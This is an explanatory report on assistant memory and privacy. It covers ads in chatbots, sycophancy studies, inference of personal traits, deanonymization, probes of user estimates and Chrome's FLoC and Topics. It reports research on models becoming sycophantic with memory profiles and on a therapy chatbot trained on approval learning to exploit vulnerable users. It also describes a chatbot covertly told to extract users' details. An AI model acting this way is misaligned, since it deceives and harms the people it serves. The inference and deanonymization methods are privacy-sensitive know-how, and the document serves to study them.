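OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, and they may now appear for adults on its Free and Go plans in some countries. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the system selects ads by their expected relevance and outcomes. If a user has personalized ads and memory switched on, it may draw on memories and recent chats. A user who turns personalization off still sees ads based on the current chat. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of clicks, and the ads do not influence ChatGPT's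 answers. Ads do not appear next to conversations about health, mental health or politics.

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the ads and other content in their feeds in most regions (Meta, 2025). It excludes some sensitive topics, such as trade union membership, from ad selection. Anthropic's help page and Venkatachary's paper do not mention using memory for advertising.

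Most of these promises cover what advertisers can see, not what the platform's own ad system can learn and use. The exclusions for sensitive topics help more because they restrict the platform itself. But overspending when tired is not obviously a health topic, and a conversation about new saucepans is not one, so the exclusions may not apply to either.

### More agreement with the user

Most of the research on the effects of memory concerns sycophancy. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 students at US colleges spend two weeks asking a chatbot whatever they normally would. Each student made 90 queries on average. The researchers then gave five models questions about personal dilemmas, with and without a student's conversations or a memory profile drawn from them. Another model judged whether each answer acknowledged any wrongdoing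 by the person asking.

With a memory profile, this kind of sycophancy rose by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout became more sycophantic with the full conversations (+25%) but not significantly so with the profile, and GPT 5.1 did not change significantly with either. Some of the effect was unrelated to the student, since synthetic conversations with no real user behind them also raised sycophancy by 15% in Llama 4 Scout and 9% in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

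Jain and colleagues also tested whether political explanations leaned towards the student's own views. They did, but only when the model could work out what those views were. GPT 4.1 Mini managed this at least roughly for 71 per cent of the students, and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45 per cent. This suggests that a cap would reduce the slant if it made the model's picture of the user less accurate. It might not reduce flattery, because a model can flatter users without an accurate picture of them.

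*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from Meta, separated these influences more cleanly. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages designed to tempt a model into agreeing when it should not, each aimed at one of 953 invented people. They measured how often 14 models agreed inappropriately when different material came before the message, compared with the message alone.

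| Material placed before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the same person | +6.97 |
| The same profile, then a long conversation with that person | +3.53 |
| The same profile, then a long conversation about maths, science and coding | +2.42 |
| Long conversation with an invented person, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Profile of a different person | Little change |
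| Long conversation about maths, science and coding, no profile | −1.45 |

Someone else's profile made little difference, so the 6.97-point increase depended on the profile fitting the person who was asking, and withholding that profile would remove the increase. A long conversation, however, raised agreement even when it came from a different person. The figures imply that the person's own conversation raised agreement by about 1.7 points, at the bottom of the range in the table, so whose conversation it was seems to have mattered very little. When the model had both the matching profile and the matching conversation, removing the profile would have cut the increase only from 3.53 points to about 1.7. Limiting what the model knows about the user would not reduce the remaining increase, though starting a new chat might.

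The profile's effect ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Together with Jain and colleagues' null result for GPT 5.1, this suggests that a developer can make a model largely insensitive to profiles without removing them. For accidental sycophancy, that would be better than a cap because users would keep the benefits of memory. It is less reassuring when a company trains its model on users' approval, as Williams and colleagues did with their therapy chatbot, because such training rewards the model for using the profile.

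These percentages do not estimate how often memory misleads real users. The people were invented, the messages were written to provoke agreement, and a real memory is usually messier than a tidy paragraph placed directly before the question. Newer models have also replaced most of those tested.

### Five days of relationship advice

In a longer Google DeepMind experiment with real users, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot remembered nothing between sessions. A second group's chatbot received summaries of earlier sessions, and a third group's received a description of the participant based on a long questionnaire about their life and personality.

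Most of the changes came from repeated use. Effect sizes are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. With each session, participants felt closer to the chatbot (0.19) and found it more competent (0.15) and more useful (0.12), whichever version they had. Over the five days, closeness rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation. Averaged over the sessions, memory added 0.03 to closeness and the questionnaire added 0.08, and chance could easily explain both. Participants did notice the personalization, rating the two personalized chatbots as much more tailored to them (by 0.67 and 0.79).

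Memory may have led people to reveal more. Participants whose chatbot remembered them disclosed an average of 3.34 personal details per session, compared with 3.04 in the group without memory (0.25, just short of statistical significance). The gap widened over the week. The groups gave similar answers when asked how much they had disclosed, so people may not have noticed that they were revealing more. If the effect is real, an assistant's memory leads users to tell it more, which in turn gives it more to remember.

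The results on advice are harder to interpret. After the first session, both personalized groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice, by 0.35 with memory and 0.41 with the questionnaire. But the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember yet, only instructions on how to personalize, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that these instructions may explain the difference. The questionnaire group later partly caught up. At the end of the week, the memory group accepted slightly more of an AI's plausible suggestions in a separate task (0.17), but neither personalized group accepted more impossible ones.

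Participants also rated how comfortable they were asking other people for advice. Their comfort fell during the week in the group without personalization and in the memory group, but the questionnaire group remained more comfortable asking experts than the group without personalization (0.29). This was the only reported effect of personalization that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. It also runs counter to the simplest worry about personal data, since the chatbot that started with the most information displaced human advisers the least.

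The trial lasted only five days and was large enough to detect moderate effects reliably, but not small ones. Nobody had trained the chatbot to keep people talking or sell them anything. The trial is useful for understanding what personal information does in a chatbot meant to help, but it didn't test the manipulative kind that a cap on personal information is meant to guard against.

### Explanations tailored to a person's job or hobby

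An assistant that remembers someone's profession can also use it to explain things. *Personalized to Persuade* tested whether this makes people more willing to follow an AI against the advice of experts. The 407 participants read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier, where experts had recommended setting money aside for risks. They decided whether to approve the budget, talked to an assistant that argued against the experts, and then decided again. Every version of the assistant used the same arguments, but some explained them with analogies from the participant's work or hobbies, and some added praise and emojis.

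The plain version of the assistant persuaded people most. Tailored explanations and warmth each made it less persuasive, and combining them brought it back to the plain version's level at most. In every group, most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Neither feature detectably changed how many people switched, so a cap on personal data would not have protected them.

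This result agrees with the political trials, in which a chatbot without personal data kept nearly all of its influence. But the assistant told people that it would base its explanations on their background, which may have put some of them off. It also used only their work, studies and hobbies, which reveal little about their weak points.

### When remembering protects people

Personal information can also keep an assistant from giving harmful advice. Suppose a user mentions in March that he has stopped drinking and asks in June for help planning a party. An assistant that remembers this can leave cocktails out of the plan. If it remembers that another user takes blood thinners, it can warn her about common painkillers that raise the risk of bleeding. An assistant under a strict cap on personal information would give both users the same advice as everyone else.

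OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) offers some evidence for this benefit. A request that looks harmless on its own can be alarming given what the user said in another chat a few days earlier. OpenAI trained a model to write short "safety summaries" of this earlier context, which ChatGPT can consult in later conversations. In tests that spanned several conversations, safe responses improved by 39 per cent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52 per cent in cases where the user might harm others. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the summaries.

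The company ran these tests itself, on cases it had designed to be difficult. It gives no starting rates, so an improvement of 52 per cent could mean a rise from 20 to 30 per cent or from 60 to 91. The tests also covered only acute danger, and forgetting a user's allergy or gambling habit might matter less or more. Still, the summaries could plausibly help, and a strict cap would rule them out.

The difficulty is that the same facts are useful to a careful assistant and a manipulative one. The profile lines that led the therapy chatbot to give a dependent user dangerous advice would make a well-trained model more cautious, so deleting them prevents both the dangerous advice and the added caution.

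OpenAI keeps the summaries only for a limited time, uses them only for serious safety concerns and keeps them separate from general personalization. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* adds that this limited use continues even when a user turns memory off. A regulator could write a similar exception into a cap, allowing an assistant to use personal facts to be more careful but not more persuasive. Enforcing it would be harder, because outsiders cannot see which facts shaped an answer. Even the list of sources that ChatGPT sometimes shows under a personalized answer may be incomplete.

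### Ways to cap an assistant's memory

Several designs would keep some of the benefits of memory while restricting what the assistant knows. Three of them already exist in some form.

| Cap | Current example | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | Claude's incognito chats; unpersonalized temporary chats in ChatGPT | Anything the user says in the current chat |
| A separate memory for each task | ChatGPT's project-only memory | Weaknesses that show up within the task |
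| A coarse profile | None in the assistants described here | Weaknesses that the whole group shares |
| Only facts the user approves | Claude's setting for sensitive topics | Harmless-looking facts that go with a weakness |

Having no memory is the simplest cap and entirely removes the effect of a stored profile. It is also the least convenient, since the photographer has to describe the camera again every time. Users may also find it hard to achieve. Deleting a chat in ChatGPT or Claude does not necessarily delete the memories made from it. If a user turns memory off for a single chat in Claude, Anthropic notes that a search from another chat can still find that conversation. An incognito chat avoids this.

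With separate memories, a shopping assistant could use a customer's shoe size without having access to what she told it about her sleep. ChatGPT's project-only memory stops information from passing into or out of a project. Claude also keeps projects separate from one another, but by default each project can draw on general memory, and chats outside a project can use information from inside it. The user has to turn off a setting to isolate the project completely.

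Separation would probably also improve answers. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested memory systems on 1,700 questions and found that they retrieved memories even for unrelated questions. Relative to length, the models then gave those memories more than twice as much weight as the question. Venkatachary describes a similar problem in Gemini as "tunnel vision", where someone who likes coffee shops asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary full of them. However, how well separation protects a user from manipulation depends on which memories reveal the user's weakness. If someone overspends at night, her shopping memory shows it, so a seller would need only that memory to manipulate her.

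A coarse profile, such as "works in health care, prefers short answers", might fit many thousands of people. None of these studies tested such profiles, but they show that making a profile shorter is not enough. In Meta's study, one paragraph about a person had a much larger effect than a long conversation with them. Jain and colleagues likewise found the largest increases with memory profiles in three of their five models. A good summary keeps the most important facts about someone, which are often the ones a sycophantic or manipulative model needs.

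Hu, Long and colleagues tested how well GPT-4o-mini resisted false claims tied to a user's profile. It scored 81 out of 100 without memory, and between 38 and 44 with memory, depending on which of four memory systems it used. The simplest system, which only retrieved old passages, did about as badly as those that organized them. The researchers also tried filtering and compressing memories, which helped only partly and often made the assistant worse at using what it should remember.

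Researchers could fairly easily test how much detail can be removed from a profile before the effect disappears. They already know that the right profile adds about seven points and the wrong one almost nothing, so they could repeat Meta's experiment with profiles that fit one person, a thousand people and a million people, and compare the results. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also suggest leaving the profile out whenever a question calls for factual correction or disagreement. The assistant could then remember a customer's shoe size but ignore her profile when judging her business plan.

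Requiring user approval could greatly reduce how much an assistant remembers. If ChatGPT had stored only what people explicitly asked it to remember, the 65 people with memories in Dash and colleagues' audit would have had 84 in total instead of 2,050. Claude requires permission only for sensitive topics such as health, religion and politics, which it does not save by default. If users allow these, a notice appears each time it saves one. It never saves some information, such as criminal history and financial account numbers.

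Approval would also let people correct a note that recorded a bad week as a diagnosis. But many would probably click "yes" to everything without reading it. They would also have to recognize which facts are risky, and few would think to withhold their favourite colour, the cue that exposed users in the therapy experiment.

Dash and colleagues trained models to reword a question before it reaches the assistant, so that it keeps its meaning but no longer reveals a sensitive fact about the person asking. More than 94 per cent of the reworded questions prevented the assistant from attributing such a fact to the user. This works well when the fact is incidental to the question, but it cannot help the user on blood thinners, who needs the assistant to know about them.

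## Language models that infer personal traits from ordinary text

Even an assistant without memory can learn about its users from what they type. The more a language model can infer from ordinary messages, the less a cap on stored data protects users.

### Guessing traits from Reddit comments

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) showed that language models could already infer personal traits from ordinary text with high accuracy. They collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit users and labelled the users by hand for eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. Given only the comments, GPT-4 matched 85.5 per cent of the labels with its first guess and 95.2 per cent within three guesses. In one example, modelled on real comments, a commuter complains about always getting stuck at an intersection "waiting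 for a hook turn". GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, because drivers make hook turns mainly there.

The comments came from forums where people tend to reveal personal details, and the test counted only labels of which the human readers were fairly certain. The 85.5 per cent therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with a person who had found an answer, and its success with a random stranger would be lower. The bigger change was in speed and price. The researchers spent about 112 hours on the labelling, and they estimate that a model does the work 240 times faster for a hundredth of the price.

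### Inference from real chat histories

People write differently to an assistant than on a forum. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) used complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. These appear to be the same donors whose saved memories Zaman and Hoque studied. Zaman and Garimella removed every message that a filter flagged as stating the writer's age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They then had Llama-3.3-70B, an open model much less capable than today's best, guess three traits from the remaining messages. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of guesses that were right with the share of each group's members that the model found.

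| Trait | Always guessing the commonest answer | Simple classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The result for country is less impressive than it looks, because the filter did not target place names or currencies, and many Brazilians could be identified by their use of Portuguese. For age, the language model barely beat the simple classifier and identified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over. Many of its errors followed stereotypes. It classed 165 of the 360 women as men, often because they had asked about technical subjects.

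Models can infer less about a person from shorter text. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), Kimi K2.6, a much newer model, classified users from one conversation instead of a whole history. It did better than always guessing the most common group only for gender and English proficiency, and it did far worse for education.

A manipulative system would have more use for a user's moods and habits than for age and gender, which are not weaknesses. Moods and habits may also be easier to infer. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) scored what AI systems produced about users from their conversations. It gave high scores to 86 per cent of the outputs about interests and 83 per cent of those about lifestyle and behaviour, compared with 50 per cent of those about place of origin.

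### Recognizing people across accounts

Enough inferred traits can identify a person. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. After the researchers removed the links, names and handles, a language model summarized each user's posts and an AI agent with web search looked for the person. The agent correctly named 226 users (67 per cent), and 90 per cent of the names it gave were right. Each search cost one to four dollars. These users had never tried to hide, so the researchers expect a lower success rate with most pseudonymous accounts.

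The agent could also apparently identify people from their conversations with an AI. Anthropic had published partly redacted transcripts in which an AI interviewed scientists about their work. Of the 33 scientists who had discussed past research, the agent appeared to identify nine correctly and two incorrectly, although nobody could fully verify the matches.

Another of their experiments is more relevant to information caps because it imitates a user who leaves and comes back under a new name. The researchers split Reddit users' comments into an earlier and a later set, at least a year apart, and had language models match the two among 10,000 candidates. With the threshold set so that 99 per cent of the matches were correct, the method found about a third of the users, using hundreds of comments per person. A company that keeps old records could therefore link many of them to customers who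 return under new accounts, if those customers write a lot.

### Estimates of the user inside the model

In all of these studies, someone asked a model to guess. Chat models may also form an estimate of the user without any such request. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for one in Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. At each layer, this model represents each piece of text as a list x of 5,120 numbers. The researchers had language models write thousands of conversations in which the user played a person of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. They added the words "I think the age of this user is" (or the equivalent for another trait) to the end of each conversation and recorded x at the last word. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that multiplies x by a list of weights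 θ and converts the sum into a probability:

p = σ(θ · x), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

On conversations held back from training, the best probes were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time, depending on the trait.

The researchers could also alter the estimate. While the model wrote its answer, they added a fixed vector v, pointing towards the desired trait, to its numbers in ten of its layers:

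x′ = x + N·v, with the strength N set to 8.

The researchers asked the model 30 questions per trait, altering it to treat the user first as one kind of person and then as the opposite kind. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the users in 93 to 100 per cent of the pairs. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the unaltered model offered direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's status to low, it answered that no direct flights existed.

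The probes' accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems that the model forms an internal estimate of a user's traits. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier that only counted short sequences in the text of the same conversations, without looking inside the model. It scored 92 to 98 per cent, about as well as the probes. The role-played users had written their traits into what they said, so in Garg's view these scores can neither establish nor rule out an internal estimate. The Hawaii answer is better evidence that such information can affect what a user gets, though artificially changing the model's internal numbers doesn't prove that the model relies on them in ordinary use.

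Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, avoided much of this problem by training their probes on bare introductions, such as "Hello I am a 16-year-old", and testing them on conversations about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits in which users never stated the trait being inferred. Counting words from the introductions would be of little use there. After conversations about stereotypically Asian interests, a probe on Google's Gemma 2 classified the user as Asian 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 7.4 per cent after neutral ones. In Llama 3.1 the figure rose only from 0 to 24.6 per cent, so models differ a great deal. Even when users stated their gender, Llama's internal estimate was wrong in up to 38.6 per cent of cases if they then discussed interests associated with another gender.

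*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) extends this work to 13 attributes in three newer open models. Its method compresses a model's internal numbers into a much shorter "user vector", from which probes can read the attributes almost as well as from the original numbers.

### Rewriting a message before it is sent

As a countermeasure, software on the user's device can remove revealing details before a message is sent. The simplest tools blank out names, places and dates. When Staab and colleagues ran a commercial tool of this kind over their Reddit comments, GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from 86 to 55 per cent. The tool worked best on comments that stated the personal detail outright and made little difference to the hardest ones, where readers had needed to infer it from context.

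Newer tools rewrite the whole text. In *GRASP* (Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh, 2026), one small model on the device plays three parts:

1. It rewrites the message.
2. As an attacker, it tries to guess the writer's traits from the new version.
3. As a judge, it checks how much of the meaning has survived, and then the cycle repeats with this feedback.

Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh tested it on comments by invented people, with a separate, stronger model as the attacker.

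| Version of the text | Traits guessed correctly | Meaning preserved (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 1.00 |
| Commercial redaction tool | 61% | 0.94 |
| Repeated rewriting by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 0.76 |
| GRASP, best balance | 26% | 0.61 |
| GRASP, most private | 20% | 0.42 |

Redaction had almost no effect here. At its most private setting, GRASP reduced correct guesses by about two thirds, but it also removed more than half of the text's meaning, as judged by another model. Each round of rewriting and checking takes about 14 seconds, and the method allows up to five rounds. The accuracy of guesses about income fell only from 56 to 54 per cent. GRASP covers only the eight traits it was trained on, which do not include health, political views or impulse buying.

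People do not do much better when they rewrite text by hand. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, asked 240 Americans to rewrite short texts so that a language model could no longer infer a particular trait. The participants succeeded 28 per cent of the time, and ChatGPT succeeded 50 per cent of the time with the same instructions. Most people paraphrased, which usually left the clue in place. A taxi driver's "driving them around" became "when I gave them rides", and the model could still infer the job.

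### Clues that go with a trait

These failures occur because a trait shows up in many details, and removing the words that name it leaves the other clues. In one text, the writer described the ghost of an executed monarch in Munich's Residenz. ChatGPT replaced the building's name with "a famous palace" but kept the monarch and the ornate halls, which were enough to point to Munich. In another, a redaction tool changed "my wife" to "a family member", and the model still guessed that the writer was married because people with families often are.

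Several weak clues can together reveal a trait with high probability. Suppose that 2 per cent of a shop's customers buy compulsively, and that writing after midnight, asking about returns and mentioning a bad day are each eight times as common among them as among other customers. If the habits are otherwise independent, a customer who shows one of them has a 14 per cent chance of being a compulsive buyer. The chance rises to 57 per cent with two habits and 91 per cent with all three. Deleting the label "compulsive buyer" from the customer's record does not change these probabilities. Hiding one of the three habits lowers the probability from 91 to 57 per cent, which is still high enough for a seller to use in targeting offers.

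### Details that a useful answer needs

A stricter tool could remove every detail that might be a clue, but the assistant needs some of them. For example, it cannot judge whether a user can afford a loan without knowing their income. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, measured how many details an answer depends on. They removed as much personal information as possible from real prompts, then restored details step by step until a judging model found the answer as good as the answer to the original prompt. Where a placeholder had replaced a name or place, software put the real one back into the answer.

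People evidently tell strong models much more than the task requires. For GPT-5, 85.7 per cent of the personal details could be removed and another 8.6 per cent made vaguer, so only 5.7 per cent had to stay as written. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, 69.7 per cent had to stay as written.

It is hard to know in advance which details matter. The search compares each answer with the answer to the full message, so it works only after the company has received everything. When Zhou and colleagues asked models to predict directly which details mattered, even the best ones did poorly. They tended to make a detail vaguer when they could have removed it, and so revealed more than necessary. The few details that must stay may also be the sensitive ones. For example, someone asking for help with debt has to mention the debt.

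### Erasing a trait inside the model

A company could instead let the message through unchanged and erase the trait from the model's internal numbers. If v is a vector of length 1 along which those numbers vary with, say, the user's status, the simplest method subtracts whatever lies in that direction:

x′ = x − (x · v)v.

A probe that reads only along v then gets the same value for every user. Other directions can still carry correlated information, such as the user's vocabulary or job, and the original words remain in the conversation, where later layers can process them again.

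Neplenbroek and colleagues used their probes to push models towards a "no information" state. For some traits, this lowered the likelihood that the models internally assigned to the stereotyped group, but their stories and recommendations generally mentioned that group more often. Pushing a model towards a group that the user had stated worked much better. That group then became the model's most likely estimate in more than 77 per cent of conversations and, for many groups, in every conversation.

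Overwriting an estimate may therefore be easier than erasing it. A company could set the same value for everybody, so that the model treats all users alike on that trait, but this would also override what they say about themselves. At high strengths, overwriting also broke the model's answers, which then consisted only of the group's name. Chen and colleagues' dashboard lets users see the model's estimates and pin them to values they choose. With a closed model, only the company can see or change these estimates.

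### Starting each session afresh

Deleting the conversation after each session makes users repeat themselves, but it can be done without knowing which clues matter. Kimi K2.6's poor results suggest that deletion would hide a good deal about age and education. In Zaman and Garimella's data, for users whose age bracket the model got right, it typically needed 70 per cent of the user's history before it settled on that bracket.

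Gender and country could be inferred much sooner, typically from the first 5 per cent of a donor's messages, the smallest portion tested. Donors had written roughly a thousand messages each on average, so 5 per cent is about 50 messages, which one long session could contain. A chatbot can also draw facts out of users. Staab and colleagues simulated a chatbot with a hidden instruction to discover where users lived, their age and their sex. The simulated users were instructed not to tell, but the chatbot was right 59 per cent of the time. The therapy chatbot trained on user feedback likewise learned to distinguish exploitable users from others whose opening messages were identical.

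Users also keep supplying new personal information. About a third of the 1.24 million messages in the original ChatGPT histories contained something personal, and these messages were spread almost evenly throughout each history. Few stated an age or gender, but about one message in 25 concerned the writer's mental state, personality or mood. An assistant whose memory was erased overnight would therefore soon receive more of the information a manipulator needs.

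## Cohort-based advertising in Chrome: FLoC and Topics

A company can describe people only as members of a group, instead of removing clues about each user. Google made the largest attempt at this in its Chrome browser. Its Privacy Sandbox, announced in 2019, was a set of tools for choosing relevant ads without tracking individuals across the web. Two of the tools, FLoC and Topics, gave each user labels that many other people shared. Google dropped FLoC in 2022 and announced the end of Topics in October 2025.

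Google meant FLoC and Topics to replace third-party cookies. A third-party cookie is a small identifying file that an outside company can store in a visitor's browser when a website carries its content, such as an ad. The company can read the file on every other site that carries its content, and so record the person's visits across those sites. Berke and Calacci (2022), in *Privacy Limitations of Interest-based Advertising on The Web*, cite an estimate that many advertising companies could observe at least 91 per cent of an average user's browsing. They also cite a 2019 Google experiment in which average ad revenue at 500 large publishers fell by 52 per cent without these cookies, which explains why Google wanted a substitute before removing them.

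### How FLoC sorted people

FLoC stands for "Federated Learning of Cohorts", although the version that Google tested used no federated learning. The Chromium Projects' *FLoC Origin Trial & Clustering* describes how it worked:

1. The browser listed the domains its user had visited in the past seven days, ignoring which pages the user had read. It left out sites that neither carried ads nor used FLoC.
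2. It converted each domain name into a fixed list of random-looking numbers, added the lists together, and recorded a 1 for each positive total and a 0 for each negative one. This method, called SimHash, tends to give similar strings of bits to people who visit many of the same sites.
3. A Google server counted how many people had each string. It divided everyone into two groups by the first bit, divided those groups by the second bit, and so on, as long as each new group had at least 2,000 people.
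4. The server numbered the groups and blocked any whose members visited sensitive sites unusually often.
5. Each browser looked up the number of its own group and gave it to websites that asked.

Suppose there are three users and each domain gets only two numbers: a recipe site gets (0.9, −0.4), a kitchen shop (0.6, 0.2), a football site (−1.1, 0.8), a bookmaker (−0.5, 0.9) and a newspaper (−0.2, −0.5).

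| User | Sites visited | Totals | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Recipes, kitchen shop, newspaper | 1.3, −0.7 | 10 |
| Ben | Recipes, newspaper | 0.7, −0.9 | 10 |
| Cem | Football, bookmaker, newspaper | −1.8, 1.2 | 01 |

Ana and Ben get the same bits, although Ben never visited the shop. If the minimum group size were two, the server would have to keep all three users together, because splitting them would leave Cem alone. If a fourth user whose string starts with 0 joined, the server could split the four users into two pairs.

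FLoC grouped people by the particular sites they had in common, and only indirectly by their interests, because the numbers did not depend on a site's subject. Two people who both bet online were no more likely to share a cohort for that reason if they used different bookmakers.

Google tested FLoC in 2021 and automatically enrolled millions of Chrome users outside Europe. The trial produced 33,872 cohorts, of which the server blocked 792, or about 2.3 per cent. With that many cohorts, a user's label carries up to 15 bits of identifying information on average, nearly half of the 33 needed to single out one person in the world.

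### The disputed 95 per cent

Early in 2021, Google told advertisers to expect from cohort-based advertising at least 95 per cent of the conversions (purchases or other actions the advertiser wants) per dollar that they got with cookies. Ravichandran (2021), who worked on Google's ads, explained the figure on a public mailing list. Google had simulated the cohorts from its own cookie data, with a minimum of 500 people in each instead of the later 2,000. It had tested them only on two kinds of ready-made Google audience, such as cooking enthusiasts and people shopping for electronics. Arnaud Blanchard, who had asked for the details, called the figure an overstatement that misled the public.

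In AdExchanger's *The Industry Reacts To Google's Bold Claim*, one data specialist was unsurprised that groups could do about as well as individual targeting, while others wanted to know what baseline Google had used. The advertising company Criteo then tested the real labels and found nothing close to 95 per cent, according to AdExchanger's *Criteo's FLoC Tests Confirm There's Way More Work Before It's Ready*, though few labels were available during the trial. Criteo pointed out that a visit to Walmart.com could mean an interest in school clothes, fishing gear or cat food. A label that vague would be of little use to a manipulative seller for the same reason that it is bad for advertisers.

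### Labels that help to identify people

Companies could combine a cohort label with other data they had on a user. EFF (2021) objected that a tracker with the label would only have to tell a browser apart from a few thousand others, instead of a few hundred million. Trackers already used fingerprinting, which combines details such as a browser's language and operating system until few people match. In an example from Mozilla's *Privacy analysis of FLoC*, a fingerprint that sorts people into 8,000 groups would leave about one person per group in a cohort of 10,000.

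A site where people log in with an email address could add each week's label to the customer's profile, without needing a fingerprint, and so learn about their browsing elsewhere. The Hacker News (2021) cited a report that companies were starting to combine FLoC labels with profiles they already held.

Labels also changed from week to week as people's browsing changed, and a sequence of labels can be unique even when every label in it is common. To measure how quickly this happens, Berke and Calacci rebuilt Google's algorithm and applied it to a year of browsing data from more than 90,000 American devices, split into 305,312 four-week histories. With a minimum cohort size of 2,000, there were about 100 cohorts each week. More than half of the histories had a unique sequence of labels after three weeks, and more than 95 per cent did after four.

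A hundred cohorts allow a million different sequences of cohorts over three weeks and 100 million over four, far more than the number of stretches in the data. Every weekly cohort met the minimum group size, with at least 2,000 members, but this protected almost nobody. A tracker using these sequences would have to recognize the same visitor on each site from week to week, but an ordinary cookie that works only within one site is enough for that.

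Adding users makes this worse, because they are split into more cohorts when the minimum cohort size is fixed. Berke and Calacci therefore consider their figures underestimates. With the 33,872 cohorts of Google's trial, two weeks of cohort assignments would allow more than a billion combinations. *Technical Report* (2025) lists another weakness, which is that an attacker can create fake users to isolate a real one in a particular cohort.

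Berke and Calacci considered several remedies. Google could have stopped updating the labels or made the cohorts larger, but either change would have made the labels less useful to advertisers. Browsers could also have frequently erased stored data, but this would have kept logging people out of websites.

### Cohorts that reveal health or race

Membership in a large group can still reveal something sensitive about a person if the members have it in common. In at least one of Google's cohorts, 2,000 or more people had only 735 different browsing histories among them, so many had visited exactly the same sites.

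Google's safeguard was a test called t-closeness. For each sensitive category of site, such as medical, religious or adult sites, Google compared the category's share of visits in a cohort with its share in the whole population. It blocked the cohort if the difference exceeded a threshold t, set at 10 percentage points. If a medical category usually accounted for 3 per cent of visits, a cohort with 12 per cent would pass, despite having four times the average share.

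Mozilla also warned that the list of sensitive categories might be incomplete, and that visits to a harmless site can correlate with visits to a sensitive one. A cohort could also look ordinary overall while its French-speaking members visited a sensitive site unusually often. The EFF added that checking cohorts for traits such as race or health would require Google to audit huge amounts of data about those traits.

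Google's test covered the sites people visited but not traits such as race or income. In March 2021, US Representative Yvette Clarke questioned Google's chief executive about discrimination through FLoC, as Digiday reported. Berke and Calacci later ran the same kind of test for race and household income, using 520 samples that each contained about 22,000 devices and matched the US population. Browsing differed clearly between racial and income groups, but cohorts with an unusually high share of one group were no more common than expected by chance.

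This result is reassuring about FLoC only under some explanations. The differences in browsing may have been too small to affect the cohorts, or the algorithm may have grouped people by other things. It may also have grouped them badly, which would fit Criteo's disappointing results. If so, a better algorithm would reveal more. Berke and Calacci's samples were small, so they used cohorts of about 30 people. The make-up of such small cohorts varies a lot by chance, which could hide a modest tendency. They did not test health, so EFF's warning that cohorts might reflect visits to sites about addiction or financial hardship remains untested.

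### Topics

Google cancelled FLoC at the start of 2022 with little explanation and proposed Topics instead. According to Google, the browser identified the topics of a person's browsing each week, such as "Country Music" or "Vegetarian Cuisine", then picked one of the top five at random, with some noise added. PPC Land (2025), a trade publication, adds that there were about 470 topics and that a site could receive up to three, one for each of the past three weeks. An advertising company could receive a topic only if it had already observed that topic for the same user.

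Topics answered several of the objections to FLoC. Users could understand the labels, and one topic out of 470 carries at most about 9 bits of information. The random choice of topic also made it harder to follow people from one site to another, because two sites could receive different topics for the same person in the same week, whereas they always received the same FLoC label. If someone's top five topics never changed and there were no added noise, two sites would receive the same topic in one week out of five, and would match for four weeks in a row in only one case in 625.

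A tracker could still collect a user's topics over time. After ten weeks, a tracker on one site would have seen an average of 4.5 of the user's five topics and could look for a similar set on another site. *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (Grib, Verna and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies showing that trackers can re-identify people from accumulated topics, though not with certainty.

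Google's researchers devised a test to measure this risk, and *Differentially Private Synthetic Data Release for Topics API Outputs* (2025) also uses it. An attacker sees the topics that every user revealed on one site over several weeks, and then the topics that one randomly chosen user revealed on a second site. The risk is the probability that the attacker correctly identifies that user. The attacker can compare two records simply by counting the weeks in which their topics differ.

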